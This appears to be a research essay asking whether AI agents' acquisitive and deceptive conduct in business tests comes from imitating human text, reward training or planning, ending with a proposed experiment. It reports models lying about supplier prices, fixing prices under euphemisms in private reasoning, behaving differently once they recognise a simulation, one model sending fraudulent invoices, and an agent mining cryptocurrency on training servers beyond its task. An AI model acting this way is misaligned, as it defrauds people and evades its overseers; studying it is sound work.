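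GPT-6 Astra beat the other five models in the table without lying, so a high score did not require dishonesty. Collusion also did not guarantee a win. TechFeed reports that in one Arena round in July, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

### What the instruction leaves unexplained

These scores can only show how a model gets money, not whether it is acquisitive, because a model that must maximise its balance has a use for every extra dollar.

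Planning explains much of the lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. After its supplier refused an honest request for a lower price, the model told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. The lie would save $175 on an order of 500 cans.

Programs can also learn to act somewhat like a cartel from rewards alone, without training on human text. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, without communicating with each other.

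Human business culture shows more clearly in how the models describe their actions. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then reconsidered it later in the same run as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Customers don't see the model's private reasoning, so using a euphemism there earns nothing from them. People who fix prices talk like this, so the model may have learned the excuse along with the practice. But post-training might also have produced the euphemism if it penalised reasoning that sounded openly dishonest.

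Some business habits that models learned from human text lost them money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an Arena in which customers almost always chose the cheapest drink. Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". The model was probably applying advice from marketing books where it did not fit. Good planning cannot explain the decision, although poor planning could.

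Fable 5 would lie about rival quotes and join cartels, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Imitation could explain this if the model had learned which kinds of misconduct business people tolerate. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoided conduct that others could easily detect. That would fit either planning or training that penalized only detected offences.

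Post-training probably explains why successive Claude models behaved so differently. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found no other deception by it. In another business simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, although a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards price-fixing. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

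The amount of sharp dealing in Anthropic's pretraining text is unlikely to have risen and fallen that quickly. Andon Labs believes that models misbehave when their training environment rewards them for it, but the company tests finished models and cannot see how Anthropic trained them. Even if such rewards explain the changes between versions, the models could have first learned these tactics from text.

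Many of the models also realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were not real. People who would never cheat a shopkeeper will bluff at poker, so conduct in a game is an uncertain guide to conduct elsewhere. Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper about the benchmark, and this knowledge seems to have made it timid. It suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were tests, placed only small orders and paid 40 percent more for the same goods.

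### Businesses with real money

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop for about a month in 2025, selling goods from a refrigerator and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. Its instructions shared a sentence with the later simulation, telling it to generate profits by stocking popular products. The programmer Willison's *Project Vend* quotes another sentence from the instructions, which told the model not to order far more than the machine and storeroom could hold.

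The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. It gave discounts to employees who asked for them, sold metal cubes at a loss, and did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks it could have bought for about $15. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests.

An instruction to make a profit is therefore not enough to make a model ruthless. Opus 4.6 was newer and more capable than the model behind Claudius, but it also spent much of its time writing to suppliers and competitors, whereas Claudius's customers chatted with it much as users chat with an assistant. If models imitate characters, Claudius would act like an obliging assistant and Opus 4.6 like a hard-nosed trader. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same model both roles.

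Later shops have also struggled. By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). At Anthropic, a second agent named Seymour Cash became Claudius's chief executive, but agents working together could still go back to acting like helpful assistants. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running another machine to give away its whole stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an AI-run store there was losing money in September 2026.

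The newest models have not made money in the real world either. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages to customers and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203, and Gemini 4 Neon lost $256.

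According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, though Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. A model imitating a typical entrepreneur would be unlikely to conclude that it should stay idle, so the choice looks more like planning, even if it was based on a guess.

A less restricted test produced worse conduct. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to "make as much money as possible". After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Billing people for things they never ordered is an old fraud, and the model's training text probably included descriptions of it. But the instruction gave the model a reason to try anything that might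 bring in money, so the invoices do not show that it was imitating fraudsters.

The same seven models earned nothing in 72 hours. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, and one, called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The volunteers in Hsee's experiment, by contrast, kept working for chocolates they could not eat. A strong general desire for money should have kept the models working.

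### Text games that reward ruthlessness

MACHIAVELLI, an older benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, allows a more direct comparison between reward and imitation. It consists of text adventure games in which players choose actions from a list and earn points by achieving goals. Pan (2026) explains in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* that the researchers labelled 572,322 scenes for changes in money, influence and other people's welfare, and for ethical violations such as deception.

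On average, agents trained by trial and error to score as many points as possible behaved less morally and sought more power than agents that chose at random. Random play is a useful baseline because the stories contain violence and intrigue that even a kind player may be unable to avoid.

Language models played the same games using what they already knew, without learning from the points. A GPT-4 agent killed 91 percent as often as the random agents did, whereas the agents trained on points behaved worse overall than the random agents. When told to behave ethically, a language-model agent passed up an achievement that required it to kill a character named Renfrew.

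This comparison suggests that rewarding an agent for winning can make it ruthless, and that training on a great deal of human text does not have as strong an effect. It is weaker evidence about pretraining alone, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to give answers that people approved of. A base model playing the same games would be a better test of imitation.

Rewards can carry human norms. People wrote these games and decided which achievements would earn points, so an agent trained to win could learn that success means gaining office or defeating rivals, even if it never imitated a human player. Andon Labs made a similar choice when it scored models only on money. Developers who train agents on tasks scored this way may pass on an acquisitive norm through the reward.

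Pan's thesis also shows that feedback can change an agent's behavior without further training. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, they became more engaging but more toxic. Competition between four such agents had the same effect. A vending agent gets similar feedback from its balance throughout a simulated year, and in the Arena it also has rivals, so it could become less honest as the year goes on. Comparing the number of lies in the first and last months would show whether it does.

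### Resources that nobody asked for

Every business test involved instructions to make money, so the most relevant evidence would come from an agent that gathered something its task did not require. The clearest reported case is ROME, an agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. In a technical report from the end of 2025, its developers wrote that during training the agent had opened a connection from one of their servers to an outside computer and had used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was mentioned in its instructions or required by its tasks.

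The developers described these actions as side effects of reinforcement learning. Trial and error encourages an agent to try unusual commands, but nothing in their account suggests that mining earned it task reward. Planning would explain the mining only if the agent had some use for the coins. Imitation is plausible because criminals who break into servers often mine cryptocurrency there, and many computer security articles describe how they do it. The account is brief and covers only one training project, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

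Fable 5's plan to gain power over a rival is less convincing evidence of acquisitiveness. It proposed becoming the rival's wholesaler to lock him into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Nobody had asked it to control anyone, but its instructions required it to make money, and dictating a competitor's prices would have helped. Fable 5 would count as acquisitive only if it had kept seeking that control after its own balance no longer mattered.

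### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate imitation, reinforcement and planning by varying the training text and the rewards independently, then giving every model the same task. They would first train ten base models on ordinary web text, adding stories about people who keep accumulating for five models and stories about people who stop once they have enough for the other five. Tice and colleagues spent roughly $35,000 per model, so ten would cost about $350,000. Researchers could add models trained on historical text later, but these differ from modern models in too many ways to serve as the main comparison.

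Each base model would then have three copies, all trained to follow instructions on the same examples, none of which mentioned money. The first copy would receive no further training. The second would be trained with rewards on tasks where extra resources made no difference, and the third on tasks where they helped. The second copy is necessary because any long course of reward training might change a model's behaviour.

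Unlike in Vending-Bench, any surplus in the task should be useless, as in the train ticket test. For example, an agent might run a stall until it earned $600 for a refrigerator. Just before the stall closed for good, the agent would be offered another $500, the password to a neighbour's account and spare computing time. The instructions would also make clear that nobody would judge the final balance.

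Suppose that the models accepted the useless money in these percentages of runs:

| Extra training text | No task rewards | Rewards where gains did not help | Rewards where gains helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stop at enough | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| People who keep accumulating | 30 | 30 | 45 |

The stories about accumulation would then have added 20 percentage points and the rewards for gain 15, each regardless of the other. If the last column showed 20 and 70 percent instead, rewards would have added 40 points in the group trained on the stories and only 10 in the other group. The models would have learned a tendency by imitating the stories, and reward training would have strengthened it.

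The researchers would measure planning by running the task again with a warning that the refrigerator might need a costly repair. A good planner would accept the extra money in this version and refuse it in the first. Some models might accept useless money because they had misunderstood the instructions, so the researchers should also ask each model what would happen to the money when the stall closed.

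The task would have to be short, since models this small could not manage a business for a simulated year. It would also have to be new, so that the models could not recognise it, as Fable 5.2 did with Vending-Bench. Training five models on each set of stories would reduce the risk of mistaking chance differences between models for an effect of the stories. If the stories had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five models trained on stories about accumulation would take the useless money more often than any of the other five.
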